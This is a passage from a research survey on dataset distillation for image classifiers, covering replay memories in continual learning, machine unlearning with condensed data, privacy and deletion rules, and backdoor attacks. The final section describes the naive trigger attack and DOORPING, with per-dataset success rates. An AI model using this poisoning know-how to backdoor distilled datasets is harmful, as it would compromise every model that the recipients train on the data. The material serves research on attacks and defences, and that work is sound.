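A common memory limit is 20 images per class, which for CIFAR-100 is 2,000 images, or about 6 megabytes. An ordinary computer could easily store the full training set, so researchers impose this limit to imitate small devices or much larger collections.

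Lee, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals*, explain why a distilled image might hold more useful information than a stored one. If the useful information is spread evenly over $N$ images, any $K$ of them hold only $K/N$ of it. Twenty images out of 500 would hold 4%, however they were chosen, while a distilled image can combine information from many. Real images share much of their information, though, so a small sample does better than this suggests. On CIFAR-100, training on 20 random images per class gives about 25% accuracy, compared with 56% for all 500.

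### Training on the memory alone

Many papers test a replay memory by discarding the network after each task and training a new one on only the memory. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this test because the score then reflects the quality of the memory. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks and with 20 images per class in memory, accuracy was 24.8% with random real images, 33.8% with ordinary distribution matching and 39.3% with the improved version.

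Splitting the classes into ten tasks changed these scores by less than half a point. A new network has nothing to forget, and the final memory holds 20 images of every class regardless of the order in which the classes arrived. The test is therefore close to an ordinary distillation benchmark, and its large gains are weak evidence about forgetting. The test remains popular, and *TGDD* (2025) used it with the same memory size and numbers of tasks.

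Wiewel and Yang (2021), in *Condensed Composite Memory Continual Learning*, also retrained their network from the memory at each task. They split datasets with ten classes into five tasks of two classes and tried two kinds of distilled memory. One holds images made by gradient matching. The other, the composite memory, stores a few components $c_i$ for each class and builds every image from them:

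$$x_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{P} w_{ij}\,c_i\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each pixel value into the range 0 to 1, and gradient matching determines both the components and the weights $w_{ij}$. A component takes as much space as an image, but a weight is a single number. For CIFAR-10, ten components and the weights for 20 images take up 30,920 numbers, while 20 separate images take up 61,440.

These are the final accuracies in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

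| Dataset | Images in memory | Random real images | Gradient-matched images | Composite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 61.4 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| MNIST | 100 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 20 | 54.9 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| SVHN | 100 | 32.3 | 53.2 | 67.0 |
| SVHN | 500 | 63.9 | 71.3 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 47.9 |

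The gain over random storage shrinks quickly as the memory grows. On CIFAR-10, the composite memory beat random storage by 15.1 points with 100 images and by 6.7 points with 500. On SVHN with 500 images, a method that stores real images and corrects the network's bias towards recent classes reached 72.7%, higher than the plain gradient-matched memory.

The comparison with random storage isn't quite fair, because the network that stored random images was trained on an equal mix of stored images and new data, which favours the newest classes. This probably mattered little on CIFAR-10, where training on random images alone gives similar scores (26.0% and 43.4%). It may have mattered more on SVHN, where Lee and colleagues got 70.9% from 500 random images alone, though with different training settings.

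### Learning from a stream

In a truly sequential test, the network keeps its weights and can forget. The hardest version is online learning, in which images arrive about ten at a time and the network trains on each one once. Distillation then has to run while the data arrives.

Sangermano, Carta and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Condensation in Online Continual Learning*, made distillation cheap enough for this with a method called OLCGM. When a new image $x$ arrives, OLCGM merges it with a stored image $s$ of the same class:

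$$s_{\text{new}} = w\,s + (1-w)\,x, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

Gradient matching has to find only the blending weights, not thousands of pixel values. The table shows accuracy in per cent after five tasks.

| Dataset | Memory | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random real images | 28.6 | 56.1 | 69.4 | 80.0 |
| MNIST | OLCGM | 37.3 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
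| FashionMNIST | Random real images | 34.2 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| FashionMNIST | OLCGM | 41.9 | 62.3 | 67.8 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random real images | 18.9 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | OLCGM | 19.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 24.1 |

The advantage disappears by 200 images, and there was none on CIFAR-10. A network that correctly classified every image from the last two of the ten classes, and no others, would score 20%. With 50 images or fewer, the CIFAR-10 networks had evidently forgotten almost everything about the earlier classes, whichever memory they used.

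Repeated blending also dilutes the old images. With equal weights, the first image would contribute less than 0.1% of the result after ten blends. The learned weights needn't be equal, but Sangermano and colleagues warn that an image can hold only a limited amount of information, and that blending beyond that limit degrades it.

Ordinary gradient matching adjusts every pixel. In the same stream, it had so little time for each update that the images stayed almost identical to the photographs they started from, and accuracy stayed within about three points of that from storing randomly chosen photographs.

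In *Summarizing Stream Data for Memory-Constrained Online Continual Learning*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023) distill images throughout each task. Their method, SSD, reserves memory slots for each class and fills them with the first real images that arrive. Every six training steps, it adjusts these images so that their gradients match those of the current batch. It also matches the distance between their average features and those of other classes' distilled images to the corresponding distance for the current batch. Slots not yet reserved hold unmodified real images.

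On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, the final accuracies were:

| Memory | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 9.0 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| With places reserved for each class | 10.7 | 21.3 | 27.2 |
| With reserved places and distillation | 12.1 | 23.0 | 28.8 |

More than half of the 3.1-point gain at 100 images comes from reserving places, which needs no distillation. Distillation itself added only 1.4 to 1.7 points, though this gain held at every size. ASER, a method for choosing informative real images, reached 11.7% with 100 images. A method that stores no images and trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs reached 12.2%. Training on all the data together gave 50.2%.

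The gains were smaller still on harder images. On Mini-ImageNet, whose photographs are 84 by 84 pixels, SSD added 1.4 to 2.0 points in total. On Tiny-ImageNet with 1,000 or 2,000 stored images, it added 0.6 points.

These gains are far below the 14.5 points that Zhao, Li and colleagues found when training on the memory alone, probably for two reasons. First, their distiller could go over each task's data any number of times, while SSD gets one pass. Gu and colleagues found that distilling at every step worked best but took too long. Second, a distiller in a stream can't use data from classes that haven't arrived yet. When Gu and colleagues distilled CIFAR-100 all at once, with 50 images per class, accuracy was 51.6%. Distilling it in ten separate groups of ten classes gave 48.9%, even without a time constraint.

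### Smaller images and class prototypes

Another way to stretch the budget is to store each distilled image in less space. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Dataset Condensation Plugin and Its Application to Continual Learning*, replace each colour channel of $H$ by $W$ pixels with the product of two thin matrices:

$$X \approx AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{H \times r},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times W}.$$

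With $r = 2$, a channel of 32 by 32 pixels takes 128 numbers to store instead of 1,024, and one of 224 by 224 takes 896 instead of about 50,000. The distiller adjusts $A$ and $B$ directly, using gradient or distribution matching. The resulting images are cruder because they can show horizontal and vertical bands but not a sharp diagonal edge, so the method depends on having more of them. Yang, Shen and colleagues report that the method reduces forgetting when the memory is small.

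Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, store as little as one synthetic image per class. Their method, ProtoCore, first averages the network's features over the real images of a class to get the class's prototype. It then searches for an image whose features are close to that prototype, using a pretrained decoder to turn a short code into an image. In later tasks, the network recomputes the image's features and adds random noise to them, which gives the classifier many slightly different examples to train on.

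The next table gives final accuracy in per cent. Its top two rows show the best method that stores no images and the best that stores 20 real images per class.

| Memory per class | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | ImageNet-1K, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images (ADC) | 18.7 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| 20 real images (PBCS) | 36.0 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 synthetic image | 18.3 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
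| 5 synthetic images | 31.2 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 9.0 |
| 20 real images and 1 synthetic | 37.5 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 14.2 |

Five synthetic images do about as well as 20 carefully chosen real ones, except on the short CIFAR-100 sequence, where they are almost five points behind. A single synthetic image is hardly better than storing nothing. The best results in every column come from adding a synthetic image to 20 real ones, which doesn't support replacing the real images. The comparison also lacks a memory of randomly chosen images trained in the same way, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from ProtoCore's training method.

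ProtoCore goes over each task 200 times, so it isn't an online method in practice. On CIFAR-100 it took 6.6 hours, compared with 9.8 for PBCS and 0.9 for iCaRL, an older method that replays real images. ProtoCore's memory took up 0.26 megabytes instead of 6.2, but the 0.26 figure is too small to include the decoder.

Synthetic images made this way can also become outdated as the network changes. Suppose a class has the real records 2, 4 and 6, and the feature is the number itself. The prototype, which is the average feature, is 4, and a synthetic record of 4 matches it. If later training changes the feature to the square of the number, the real average becomes about 18.7, but the synthetic record gives 16. A stored photograph of a cat, by contrast, remains a correct example however much the network changes.

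To limit this drift, Nguyen, Dao and colleagues also store each class's original prototype and keep the synthetic image's features close to it. But the prototype comes from the old network, and without the real images it can't be recomputed for the new one.

### Harder images

Gradient matching can do worse than storing randomly chosen images. Lee and colleagues distilled groups of similar classes, such as types of car. With 50 images per class, networks trained on random photographs of cars reached 19.5% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for networks trained on gradient-matched images. Matching one class at a time reproduces what all cars have in common, such as wheels and roads, and neglects the details that distinguish an ambulance from a limousine.

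Matching the combined gradient of all the classes raised accuracy to 28.3%. Lee and colleagues then tested this approach, with added image transformations, in sequential replay. The network learned to classify lizards, then trucks, then insects, with ten stored images per class. Final average accuracy was 6.7 points higher than with storing randomly chosen images. The network was told which task each image belonged to, which makes the problem easier. A continual learner also can't contrast a class with a similar one that hasn't arrived yet.

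Distilled images can still help on a large dataset if the memory is tiny. *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026) tested sequential learning on ImageNet-1K with a memory of 200 to 1,000 images, or at most one per class. Its distilled images beat random photographs at every memory size. Mittal and colleagues found that selected real images do better on ImageNet-1K, but they compared larger sets of 10 and 50 images per class, so the two results don't conflict.

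### Tasks that arrive at many clients

Hospitals that train a model together may also encounter new diseases over time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning*, starting with 20 clients and adding five with each new task. In their method, ECoral, each client distils its own data into a fixed-size memory and replays it locally. The clients send model weights, which the server averages, so the server never receives the distilled images and doesn't have to combine separately distilled sets.

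ECoral builds on SSD, which needs the total number of classes in advance to reserve memory for each one. ECoral instead divides the memory again at every task. If a client has room for 100 images and each task adds ten classes, it keeps ten images per class after the first task, five after the second, and eventually one.

Clients also hold different classes, so their distilled images can have conflicting effects on the shared model. To reduce this conflict, the clients jointly train a small generator that produces features for classes a client lacks. Each client uses these features to keep its distilled images distinct from other classes.

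The table shows accuracy in per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$, averaged over the tasks and then after the last one.

| Dataset | Random real images | iCaRL | ECoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 36.7 / 18.7 | 43.9 / 21.8 | 49.2 / 28.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | 35.7 / 18.7 | 36.5 / 22.8 | 38.8 / 20.9 |
| Caltech-256, 16 tasks | 24.2 / 20.9 | 26.7 / 23.5 | 31.1 / 21.7 |

On the two harder datasets, iCaRL did better after the last task, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage shrinks on complex images. For a longer test with 50 tasks, they give two incompatible averages, 32.4% and 91.0%.

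Distillation probably accounts for less than half of the gain on CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues appear to have added the components one at a time. Dividing the memory better raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, and the distillation steps together added another 3.6. The remaining 7.4 points came with a loss that trains the new network to imitate the previous one's outputs. A client could use this loss without distillation.

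### Does a distilled memory satisfy a rule against keeping records?

Some organisations must delete old records for legal reasons, and several of these papers present distillation as a way to keep learning anyway. Yang, Shen and colleagues write that storing condensed data instead of raw data avoids privacy problems. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues argue that distillation protects privacy because the synthetic images are not identical to real ones, while Sun and colleagues argue that it does so because people cannot make sense of the images.

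These arguments don't show that a distilled set is anonymous, so the GDPR's limit on how long an organisation may keep data that identifies people could still apply.

Some of the methods clearly fail to keep the original data private. SSD stores real photographs alongside the distilled ones, and its distilled images are initialized from real ones. Zhao and Zhang's audit found the most leakage with this kind of initialization. OLCGM stores weighted averages of real photographs, and an average of only two or three may still show them. The most accurate version of ProtoCore keeps 20 real images per class. Its purely synthetic version is more promising, but a prototype based on very few patients could still reveal something about them.

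The experiments described here measured accuracy, forgetting and resource use, but they don't show whether any of these memories would meet a deletion rule. An organisation that isn't allowed to keep anything derived from individual records could consider methods that store no images, which did about as well as ProtoCore with one image per class. However, some of those methods keep copies of old models, which can also leak training data.

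### If the memory is corrupted

A distilled set sent to a contractor may train one model, but a corrupted set in a replay memory would keep training the same model for as long as the organisation uses it. In the CIFAR-100 test by Gu and colleagues, each training step combines ten new images with 100 from the memory. If the memory holds 100 images, one stored during the first task is reused about 4,500 times over the next nine tasks, while a new photograph normally appears once.

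Without replay, a network that has learned a backdoor could forget it, along with its other old abilities, while training on clean data for new tasks. Replay is meant to prevent this forgetting, but it would also train the network on the trigger again along with the rest of the old task. Starting again with a new network wouldn't help if that network also trains on the memory, as it does in Wiewel and Yang's method.

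The damage could also spread within the memory. In a composite memory, one altered component can affect every image of its class. Wiewel and Yang also train the network that distils each new task partly on the existing memory, so a corrupted set could influence later sets. OLCGM might weaken a trigger by blending it with clean images, but only while images of the same class are arriving or the memory is being reorganised for new classes.

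All the distillers in these experiments were honest, so the results don't show how long a backdoor would survive or how far it would spread. A useful test would corrupt the distilled images stored for the first task and measure the attack success rate after each later task, with and without replay. An organisation that has deleted the original records could discard the corrupted images but not replace them.

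## Does distillation make it easier to delete data from a model?

An organisation that deletes someone's record from its files may still have a model trained on that record. Several research groups have used distilled data to remove the record's influence from the model without fully retraining it. This works best for removing a whole class of images. However, a distilled set made before the deletion request also depends on the deleted record, so the organisation may have to remove the record's influence from the set as well as the model.

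### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training starts from random weights, so a training procedure $A$ can turn the same data $D$ into many different models. *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard definition. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact for a forget set $F$ if

$$U(A(D), F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

which means that it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining without $F$. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to this, by some stated measure of distance.

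Changing a model's outputs isn't enough to delete data from it, as the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out. A programmer could add a line of code that stops a network from answering "truck". Its accuracy on trucks would fall to 0%, but everything it had learned from photos of trucks would still be in its weights.

SISA, a well-known method for exact unlearning, reduces retraining by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each. After a deletion, only the models whose shards held the deleted records need retraining. Even so, *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes the computation required by exact methods as prohibitive for large networks. Approximate methods usually train the existing model a little longer on the retain set, or push it away from what it learned from the forget set. Replacing the retain set with a distilled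 version makes this extra training faster, and distilling the forget set lets the model unlearn many records from a few images.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studies model distillation, which, unlike dataset distillation, doesn't involve a small synthetic dataset. The method first suppresses an ability in a language model, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, on the first model's outputs.

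### A smaller retain set

Khan (2024), in *Dataset Condensation Driven Machine Unlearning*, prepares condensed images before any request arrives:

1. A trained network sorts the images of each class into clusters with similar features. In the CIFAR-10 tests there were 450 clusters per class, or about 11 images per cluster.
2. The method blends each cluster into one image, a weighted average whose features match the cluster's average features.
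3. When a request arrives, it uses the blended image for every cluster that contains no forgotten record. For the other clusters, it uses the remaining real images.
4. It retrains the network in three parts. The first part trains on the reduced retain set, which changes the features it passes on and makes the middle part's knowledge outdated. The middle part then gets one pass over the same set. The last part trains on a few images per class taken from the test data.

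These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Request | Method | Time (seconds) | Accuracy on retained data (%) | Accuracy on forgotten data (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of images | Retraining | 241 | 98.9 | 82.5 | 50.2 |
| Random 10% of images | Khan's method | 170 | 94.8 | 86.0 | 53.2 |
| One class | Retraining | 80 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
| One class | Khan's method | 9 | 92.2 | 82.7 | 52.5 |

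The network retrained without the randomly deleted images still classifies 82.5% of them correctly, because it has learned from similar ones. Unlearning should therefore aim to match the retrained network's accuracy on the deleted images, which is not always zero. Khan's method comes fairly close to this target for random deletion.

When used to delete a whole class, the method was nine times faster than retraining but didn't work. The network still recognised 83% of the class's images, and three other networks recognised between 37% and 92%. One possible reason is that the last part of the network trains on test images of every class, and the paper doesn't mention leaving out the class to be deleted.

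The membership attack's score obscures this failure. The attack tries to distinguish forgotten images from test images by the network's loss on them. A retrained network has a high loss on the whole missing class, so the attack succeeds 94% of the time. Here, a score near 50% means the network treats the forgotten class like any other, although such a score would normally suggest good privacy. Khan's combined score evidently rewards this result, because the method ranks above retraining on it.

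### Condensing only what is far from the forgotten records

Khan (2025), in *Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster*, drops the three-part training and uses the condensed images with existing unlearning methods. The condensation method, Blend, clusters and matches images with small random networks, and it made sets of up to ten images per class in 8 to 18 seconds. With ten images per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.0%. Khan measured 32.2% for ordinary distribution matching, but Zhao and Bilen had reported 48.9% for the same method.

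The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first without condensation and then with it. Fine-tuning trains the old model further on the retain set. The accelerated version, also Khan's, squares the loss on retained data and pushes the losses on forgotten images to resemble those on test images.

| Request | Method | Time (seconds) | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on forgotten data (%) | Attack score (%) |
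|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | Retraining | 1,142 / 225 | 80.4 / 62.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.8 / 50.5 |
| One class | Fine-tuning | 578 / 112 | 81.2 / 77.8 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 50.2 / 55.4 |
| One class | Accelerated | 76 / 16 | 77.0 / 77.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 48.3 |
| Random 10% | Retraining | 1,132 / 665 | 86.8 / 80.7 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 50.5 / 50.1 |
| Random 10% | Fine-tuning | 562 / 332 | 88.1 / 86.6 | 93.3 / 93.4 | 52.5 / 54.4 |
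| Random 10% | Accelerated | 76 / 47 | 86.2 / 86.2 | 86.2 / 85.4 | 51.9 / 52.0 |

These times exclude preparation, which took about 53 seconds for the class and 40 seconds for the random images. Including it, condensation made accelerated fine-tuning 8% faster for a class and 14% slower for random images, so most of the speed-up comes from the new loss. The attack score uses a version of LiRA, which relies on a model's confidence, so it may make a method that trains the losses to look alike seem more effective than it is.

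Condensation helps less when images are deleted at random, because the deleted images are spread over many clusters. If a cluster has five images and 10% of all images are deleted, the chance that it loses none is $0.9^5$, or 59%. On SVHN, where the clusters were much larger, condensation shrank the retain set by only 1.6%.

A model can also forget too much. One method Khan tested pushes the network's outputs on forgotten images towards those of an untrained network. It cut accuracy on randomly deleted images to 28%, compared with 87.5% for retraining. The attack score rose to 83% because the network did unusually badly on the deleted images, which made them stand out.

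Khan also tried condensing the entire retain set, in a test on CINIC-10 with 10% random deletion. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at about 87%, compared with 73% on unseen images. Condensing only the clusters without forgotten images lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to 72.5%. Khan's explanation is that blended images can end up close to the forgotten ones and cause the network to relearn them. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise treats the retained records most similar to the forgotten ones as the most sensitive.

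### QuickDrop

*QuickDrop* (Dhasade, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the retain set and the forget set with distilled data in federated learning. The distilled images never leave the client's device.

1. Each client computes gradients on its real images anyway while training the shared model. It uses them again to make one synthetic image per 100 real ones by gradient matching. The synthetic images start as real photographs.
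2. The client adds an equal number of unaltered real images, which improves the later repair.
3. When a request arrives, the clients that hold the forget set train for one round in reverse. If $S_F$ is the stand-in for the forget set, each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\nabla L_{S_F}(\theta)$, which raises the loss instead of lowering it.
4. The clients with remaining data then train normally on their stand-ins for two rounds, to repair the damage.

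Dhasade and colleagues removed one class of CIFAR-10 from a model trained by ten clients with very uneven data:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 7,240 | 0.81 | 74.95 |
| FedEraser, which reuses stored model updates | 3,402 | 0.01 | 69.67 |
| The same reverse training on real data | 1,047 | 1.03 | 74.83 |
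| QuickDrop | 16 | 0.85 | 70.48 |

The reverse round alone cut accuracy on the other classes to 37.7%, so the repair is essential. Extra distillation raised the final accuracy to 74.55%, but it doubled the number of gradients clients had to compute on real data.

QuickDrop is fast because it processes about 1,000 images instead of tens of thousands. Half of those images seem to be real, and the paper doesn't test what happens if clients keep only real images, so it is unclear how much the distillation contributes.

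The speed-up of 464 times may also be too high. The original training took 5,360 seconds, including 2,948 for distillation, leaving 2,412 seconds for 200 rounds of ordinary training. Yet the paper lists 7,240 seconds for 30 rounds of retraining and doesn't explain the difference. If retraining also takes about 2,412 seconds, the speed-up is closer to 150 times, and it takes two deletion requests instead of one to save more time than distillation used.

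Dhasade and colleagues also ran a membership attack. It labelled under 1% of the forgotten images as members, as it did for the retrained model. It labelled 71.6% of the retained data as members, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. These numbers are close to the models' accuracy on the same data, so the attack adds little to the accuracy results. It also doesn't measure how many members an attacker could identify at a very low false positive rate.

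QuickDrop can also reverse a deletion. In a test with 20 clients, training on the synthetic images raised accuracy on the forgotten class from 0.7% to 74.4%. Dhasade and colleagues present this as useful if someone withdraws a deletion request. But it also shows that the synthetic images still contain most of the information needed to recognize the class, so a client that has to delete the data permanently must delete them too.

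### Condensed graphs and newer work

In a graph, such as a set of papers linked by citations, deleting one record also affects its neighbours, because graph networks combine each record's features with those of the records around it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TCGU*, condense the graph before any deletion request. After a deletion, they adjust the condensed graph to match the average features and class relationships of what remains of the original, then train a new network on it. Neither step uses the deleted records, which suits an organisation that has to erase them immediately. *From Machine Learning to Machine Unlearning* (2024), however, argues that current rules don't prohibit using the data while the request is being processed.

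Li and colleagues deleted 20% of the training records. On Cora, a small citation graph, unlearning took 2.1 seconds and retraining took 9.8, but condensing the graph beforehand took 44 seconds, so the method saves time only from the sixth deletion request onward. On the much larger Arxiv graph, condensing took 327 seconds and unlearning took 5.7, compared with 396 for retraining, so the method saved time from the first request. The unlearned model scored 66.4 on Arxiv, compared with 68.7 for the retrained one. Across three graphs, a membership attack had an AUC of 0.508 to 0.527 on the unlearned networks, close to the 0.502 to 0.515 on retrained networks.

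The result is still approximate because the method freezes the old condensed features, which also summarise the deleted records, and adds a small correction. The attack results are also averages, and *Mitigating privacy risks in graph condensation* (2026) questions whether common membership attacks properly measure the privacy of condensed graphs.

Newer work on graph unlearning has mostly taken other directions. *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* replaces the usual training with a system of linear equations, which it solves again after each deletion. Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026), in *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, compared methods on efficiency, usefulness and forgetting, and concluded that none fully meets all three standards. For federated learning, *FedCARE* (2026) trains an image generator on the server once and reuses it for later deletion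 requests in place of retained data. Because this training happens before any request arrives, the generator could have the same problem as an old distilled set.

### What an old distilled set still contains

Suppose a class has the real records 2, 4 and 6, and the distiller publishes the values 3 and 5, which have the same mean, 4. If the person whose record is 6 asks for it to be deleted, the remaining records have a mean of 3, but the published set still has a mean of 4. Any model later trained on the published set will still reflect the deleted record.

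Replacing the set can create a new leak, because anyone who has both versions and knows the number of records can recover the deleted 6 by subtraction. The same problem arose with the hospital that added a patient between two releases.

A distilled set kept for future use is stored state, and it needs updating along with the model. Research on unlearning has long treated such stored information as part of the problem. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the unlearning algorithm updates its stored state after each request. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) distinguishes ordinary unlearning, which may continue from an unpublished internal model, from "perfect" unlearning, which must continue from the published one.

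How much the distiller must recompute depends on the method:

| How the distiller made the set | What the deleted record influenced | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Blended clusters, as in Khan's methods | Mainly the image for its own cluster | That image |
| Distribution matching with random networks | The synthetic images of its class | That class |
| Gradient matching | Its own class, and the others through the shared network | The whole set |
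| Trajectory matching | The expert networks | The experts and the whole set |
| Any method with soft labels from a teacher | The teacher, and so every label | The teacher and all the labels |

Even Khan's clusters aren't perfectly separate, because the deleted record also affected where the clusters lie. *Scalable Graph Condensation with Evolving Capabilities* (2025) similarly provides a clear link between original and condensed records for graphs.

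Traces of a record can also spread from one model to another. *IDSISA* (2026) speeds up SISA by using models from unaffected shards to help teach the model that needs retraining. This is exact for a first request. But if the model for shard B has helped retrain the one for shard A, and someone then asks to delete a record from shard B, retraining B alone isn't enough, because the model for shard A also contains traces of that record. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) addresses this problem in model distillation by retraining the affected part of the student after a deletion from the teacher's data. QuickDrop has the same problem, because clients make their synthetic images while training a shared model that has learned from everyone's data.

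### When someone else already has a copy

A recipient can't recompute a distilled set without the real records, but it can ask the distiller for a new set, delete the old one and retrain its models, which is quick on so few images. If the distiller kept a list of which records went into which image, the recipient could instead drop the affected images. Without a list, it could drop all images of the record's class, provided the images and labels of the other classes don't depend on the deleted record. None of these steps removes the record from copies the recipient has passed on, or from models others have trained on them.

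Data is easier to delete if each contributor distils separately. In FedSD2C, each client distils images using only its own data and a public autoencoder, then uploads them once. The server can delete one client's upload and retrain on the rest, which gives the same result as if that client had never taken part. This doesn't work in FedDM after the first round, because the other clients' later images depend on a model trained on the deleted client's images.

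A single distiller could copy this approach by splitting its data into many blocks and distilling each one separately, so that it would have to recompute only one block after a deletion. But when researchers tested this with two sources, sets distilled separately were less accurate than sets distilled jointly. A smaller block also reveals more about each record in it.

Another option is to distill the data with differential privacy. If the distilled set satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 1$, little of any one record's influence can remain. The guarantee weakens with each deletion, and after ten the budget could be as high as $\varepsilon = 10$. The guarantee also does not settle whether a regulator would accept this as deletion.

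### Deleting one person

*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between removing a class, a client and individual records. Someone who invokes a right to deletion usually wants individual records removed, and the strong results for removing classes don't apply to removing records.

QuickDrop can remove a client's data from a model, which is enough to delete one person's data if each client is a single person's phone. Dhasade and colleagues tested this with 20 clients. When the clients' data differed greatly, accuracy on the deleted client's images was 11.6%, compared with 10.5% for retraining. When the data were similar, the figures were 68.6% and 70.8%. In the second case, a model that had forgotten nothing would probably score about the same, so accuracy is not a useful test of whether the deletion worked.

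If the client is a hospital and one patient asks for deletion, QuickDrop has no distilled stand-in for that patient's records, because it distils whole classes. Dhasade and colleagues suggest distilling smaller subsets of each class. But *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) points out that nobody knows in advance which records people will ask to delete. It proposes treating those records as a new, virtual client. The hospital could train in reverse on the records themselves, so it hardly needs a distilled stand-in for a handful of them. It would still need one for the retain set, and its existing one was made partly from the patient's records.

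Khan's clusters suit this case better than the results for random deletion suggest. Deleting one CIFAR-10 image affects only one of 4,500 clusters, so blended images could replace all the other clusters and shrink the retain set to about 9% of its size. Neither of Khan's papers tests a request that small. Average accuracy would be almost the same whether or not the model had forgotten the image, so a test would require training many models with and without the image, unlearning it from the models that had it, and checking whether LiRA could still tell the two groups apart.

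## How can the distiller plant a backdoor?

Liu and colleagues tried stamping a trigger onto one or two finished distilled images, and it mostly failed. Altering many more would be hard to hide because a distilled set is so small. A dishonest distiller can instead add the trigger to the real data before distilling it, since a few hundred altered photographs are easy to hide among 50,000. But distillation may average the trigger away.

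Suppose the distiller stamps a white square in the corner of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, chosen at random, and labels all 500 of them "airplane". They make up about 9% of the airplane class, so in the average airplane image the corner is only about 9% of the way from its usual colour to white. Distribution matching with linear features reproduces only this average. Each synthetic airplane would have a slightly brighter corner, and a network trained on these images would be unlikely to learn to associate a white square with airplanes.

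### The naive attack and DOORPING

Liu and colleagues tried exactly this, with a square of four pixels, and called it the naive attack.

Their second attack, DOORPING, adjusts the trigger's pixels before each update of the synthetic images so that the trigger strongly activates one influential unit near the network's output. It then stamps the new trigger on a random 1% of the real images, and distillation continues as usual. A trigger that strongly affects the network should also have a stronger effect on the synthetic images. The adjustment has to be repeated because the network keeps changing. When Liu and colleagues optimised the trigger only once, the attack's success fell sharply after several rounds.

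They tested both attacks on four datasets with ten classes each. One of them, STL10, contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but larger, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They distilled ten images per class with the original two-level method and with gradient matching, using either AlexNet or a small convolutional network (ConvNet). The recipient trained the same kind of network. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in per cent.

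| Distillation and network | Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, AlexNet | Naive | 10.3 / 86.7 | 69.2 / 64.6 | 12.3 / 42.8 | 79.7 / 72.9 |
| Two-level, AlexNet | DOORPING | 100 / 86.8 | 99.9 / 63.5 | 99.9 / 43.8 | 97.0 / 75.9 |
| Two-level, ConvNet | Naive | 12.6 / 80.3 | 10.5 / 47.8 | 13.6 / 36.3 | 71.2 / 37.2 |
| Two-level, ConvNet | DOORPING | 100 / 80.4 | 100 / 47.6 | 100 / 37.1 | 100 / 37.5 |
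| Gradient matching, AlexNet | Naive | 11.8 / 75.7 | 13.3 / 35.8 | 9.8 / 30.5 | 33.3 / 41.2 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | DOORPING | 100 / 75.1 | 100 / 36.4 | 81.1 / 31.7 | 69.3 / 41.9 |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | Naive | 10.2 / 73.2 | 11.3 / 31.0 | 9.3 / 32.1 | 43.0 / 21.5 |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | DOORPING | 100 / 73.4 | 100 / 30.8 | 98.1 / 33.1 | 100 / 20.3 |

A success rate of about 10% means the trigger had no effect, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the attacker's class. The naive attack had a clear effect in only five of the 16 combinations, four of them on SVHN. DOORPING reached at least 97% in 14 of the 16, and its results in the other two varied a lot between runs.

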